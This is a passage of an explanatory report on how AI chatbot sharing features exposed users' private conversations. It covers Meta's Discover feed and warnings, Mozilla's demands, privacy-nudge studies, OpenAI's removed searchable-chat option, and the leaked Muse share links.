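The control was useful only to people who knew they had posted something. Deleting a chat might not have removed the post. On a help page from 2026, Meta tells users that deleting all their chats and media does not delete their public posts, which they have to remove separately. Someone who cleared their whole history could easily assume the posts were gone too. The page describes a later version of the app, so the rule may have been different in June 2025.

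### What Mozilla asked for

The Mozilla Foundation changed its mind about the remedy, or at least about what it could get. In what appears to be the first version of its petition, it told Meta to shut down the Discover feed until "real privacy protections" were in place. It also wanted Meta to prevent public sharing without informed consent, disclose how many users had unknowingly shared private information, provide a way to keep data from all Meta platforms out of AI training, and notify everyone whose conversations might have become public.

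A version dated 12 June no longer called for a shutdown. By then, according to the foundation, more than 10,000 people had signed and Meta had been in touch to hear their concerns. The foundation now made four demands:

1. Visual signs that make it unmistakable when a prompt and its response are becoming public.
2. Clearer wording, both at the moment of sharing and wherever the shared chat appears.
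3. Familiar controls, such as the standard menu that phones use for sharing.
4. Notices to people who had already posted publicly, with instructions for permanently deleting anything they had shared by mistake.

The 10,000 signatures are weaker support for the four demands than they seem. The foundation introduced the demands after reporting the signatures, so many people had probably signed the call to close the feed instead.

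The first three demands concern future posts. Only the fourth would have helped somebody whose medical question was already public. Meta would not have had to judge who had posted by accident, because it could have sent every poster the same message: "These chats are public. Do you want to keep them that way?" People who had shared on purpose would have lost only a few seconds. None of the coverage reports that Meta sent such a message.

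Meta improved the wording of the app's sharing menu. *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy* (Willison, 2025) includes a screenshot of the menu from 3 August. One option, "Post to feed", offered to "share this conversation to the public feed so anyone can see it". The other created a share link to send the chat to "specific people".

This menu probably helped someone like Carol more than the warning screen did. If she wants to show the chatbot's answer to her daughter, she can see an option for that, and she can tell what the other option does by comparing the two descriptions. She doesn't have to work out whether a general caution applies to her.

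### Do people act on warnings?

Willison, a software developer, praised the new wording as clear enough for anyone to understand, but he still thought the button was a mistake. He argued that people using an app look for the shortest route to what they want and treat any message in the way as something to skip. Among millions of users, some will tap things without understanding the consequences.

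His general point is persuasive, but his example doesn't test it. He cited Futurism's June article about people publishing humiliating secrets, which appeared seven weeks before his screenshot. He acknowledged that Meta might have updated the text recently, so the article is evidence that an earlier design failed, but not that people ignored the August wording.

UnHerd went further and called warnings "useless when users don't understand they're publishing to a feed in the first place". But a warning can help those users most, because it can tell them that they are publishing, though it is difficult to get them to read it.

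In the experiment mentioned in the previous section, ten computer science students using a mock-up of ChatGPT became more careful once a panel flagged personal details in their messages. A second paper, *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026), appears to cover the same experiment and describes the panel and its effects in more detail.

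Before the experiment, all ten students said that people could protect sensitive information by leaving it out of their messages. But in the first session, without the panel, eight showed no sign of thinking about this and disclosed most of the sensitive details in their materials.

In the second session, the panel opened whenever a student tried to send a message containing a name, email address, phone number, home address, social security number or date of birth. It listed the details it had found and offered to remove each one, make it vaguer or replace it with a fake one. The students then withheld or disguised most of the sensitive information. One said that if they had to go out of their way to use such a feature, they would probably "just send the message straight away".

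The students paid far less attention to general advice. Only two opened the panel's questions and answers about privacy, and only one read any of them. This counts against Meta's warning, which gave the same advice about "personal or sensitive information" whatever the chat contained. A warning that said "This chat includes your phone number" would have been harder to ignore.

Even a panel like this would have missed much of what embarrassed people on the Discover feed. It checked for six kinds of identifying detail, so it might have caught the phone number of the man who wanted to post in Facebook groups. Carol's question about her tablets contains none of these and would have gone through without a warning. Two students also found the panel tedious when it kept flagging things they didn't consider sensitive, which may be why a company would prefer to warn people only once.

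A researcher was also on the video call throughout, which may have made the students more careful about the panel's warnings than they would have been alone.

An older study examined a decision closer to the one Meta's users faced, which was whether to publish something. In *A Field Trial of Privacy Nudges for Facebook* (2014), Wang and colleagues changed the Facebook website for 28 users over six weeks. One change reminded them who could see what they were about to post, and another briefly delayed publication so they could reconsider. The researchers concluded that reminders about the audience could prevent unintended disclosures without being much of a burden. People found the delay both useful and annoying.

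Both studies suggest that notices can change behaviour when they appear at the right moment and tell people something specific. Neither tested a one-time warning like Meta's, so they don't show how many accidental posts it prevented. Even a warning that stopped nine in ten accidental posts would have left some people's medical questions public, and whether that is acceptable depends on how valuable the feed was to everyone else.

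### OpenAI gives up on a similar option

OpenAI faced the same choice that summer and removed the feature that let ChatGPT users make shared chats searchable. Users who created a share link could tick a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable", which was empty by default. A line underneath explained that ticking it allowed the chat to appear in web searches. Fast Company then found thousands of ChatGPT conversations in Google's results, according to Morris (2025), in *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*.

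OpenAI at first defended the labelling as "sufficiently clear". It then withdrew the option and began working to remove the chats from search engines. Its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, said the feature "introduced too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things".

OpenAI removed the checkbox that made chats searchable because too many users were likely to tick it by mistake, though it could have answered, like Meta, that users had chosen to make their chats public. Willison agreed with the removal because so few people who share a chat also want it on Google. He suspected that some users would assume the option meant something else because it made so little sense.

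That reasoning applies only partly to Meta. Many people wanted an audience for their AI-generated pictures, so the Discover feed as a whole had more value than OpenAI's checkbox. The benefit of a public feed of strangers' health questions is much less clear. Meta could have kept the pictures and removed the chats, which is roughly what reporters thought it was doing in June.

Fortune reported on 22 August, citing Business Insider, that Meta, unlike OpenAI, still allowed search engines to index shared chats. Fortune added that Google had once let conversations with its chatbot Bard appear in its search results before removing them.

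A similar problem arose at Anthropic a year later, in July 2026, when Reddit and X users warned that they could find Claude conversations through Google, along with documents and small apps people had made with the chatbot. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) confirmed that some of the shared creations were still in the search results on the Monday afternoon after the warnings. As Axios pointed out, most people who share something with a friend or colleague probably don't expect a search engine to find it.

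### Vibes replaces the Discover feed

In August the Discover feed was still the first thing people saw when they opened the iPhone app, and Willison remarked that Meta did not seem keen to lose it. On 25 September 2025, Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos. Gánem (2025) reported in *Meta Launches Short-Form AI-Generated Video Feed* that Vibes would replace Discover, and Briefly's *Meta AI funnels AI videos from creators into new 'Vibes' feed* described it as "focused solely on video, not prompts".

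Meta says plainly on a 2026 help page that posts are public and will appear in the feed, on the user's profile and in search results. It also says that people can post only AI-generated videos, so a still image has to be turned into a video first.

Carol cannot post her conversation about a rash to a feed that accepts only videos, even if she misunderstands every label in the app. No warning could have ensured that. People can still reveal things about themselves or others in a video, but they are unlikely to make one while asking for medical advice.

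Meta's *Introducing Vibes* presented the new feed as a source of creative inspiration and mentioned neither the Discover feed nor privacy, so the change doesn't amount to an admission that the critics were right. Meta may have decided that videos would attract more viewers than chats. The announcement also left out what would happen to conversations people had already posted.

### Lawmakers and regulators

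Two letters to or from officials mentioned the feed, but neither was mainly about it. In August 2025, ten US senators cited Wired's report on the feed in a letter about children and chatbots. In October, 36 groups cited The Washington Post's report in a letter to the Federal Trade Commission about advertising.

No regulator appears to have announced action over the Discover feed. UnHerd mentioned the European Union's privacy law, which allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's global revenue, but did not identify an investigation into the feed. It complained that regulators rarely enforced the law against AI companies.

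Meta made its June changes within days of the press coverage, when the foundation's petition was already circulating. Publicity is the most likely reason Meta added the warning screen, although the company did not say so.

### The Muse share links

In October 2026 Meta had another problem with shared chats, this time in Muse, its AI agent. Muse let users create share links to their conversations, much as ChatGPT does.

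A share link is private only if outsiders can't find its address. Muse's addresses contained long random codes that nobody could realistically guess. But Meta had put the codes in a part of the address that computers look up when someone opens a link, and some services keep searchable records of those lookups. Researchers at the security firm Claroc found the full addresses in such records and could generally open the conversations without logging in, according to TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026).

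Claroc found more than 6,800 web addresses and inspected a few hundred of the pages. Most were unremarkable, but others included a small-business owner's loan application, a revenue review marked for a company's chief executive, and a property investor's report with addresses, mortgages and income. Washenko (2026), in *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*, said researchers had "accessed 6,800 shared conversations", but TechSpot's account makes clear that this was the number of web addresses they found.

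Claroc reported the fault to Meta on 8 October, and by 20 October Meta had suspended the sharing feature. A spokesperson said the company was considering changes to how people could discover the links. Claroc found no evidence of misuse, though it could not tell whether anyone else had found the addresses. It did not contact the people involved, so it could not confirm whom they had meant to share with.

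The Discover feed worked as Meta designed it, and the dispute was about whether users understood the design. With Muse, a user who fully understood the feature could send a link to one colleague and still expose the conversation to strangers. A better warning screen would not have prevented this, because the mistake was in how Meta built the links.
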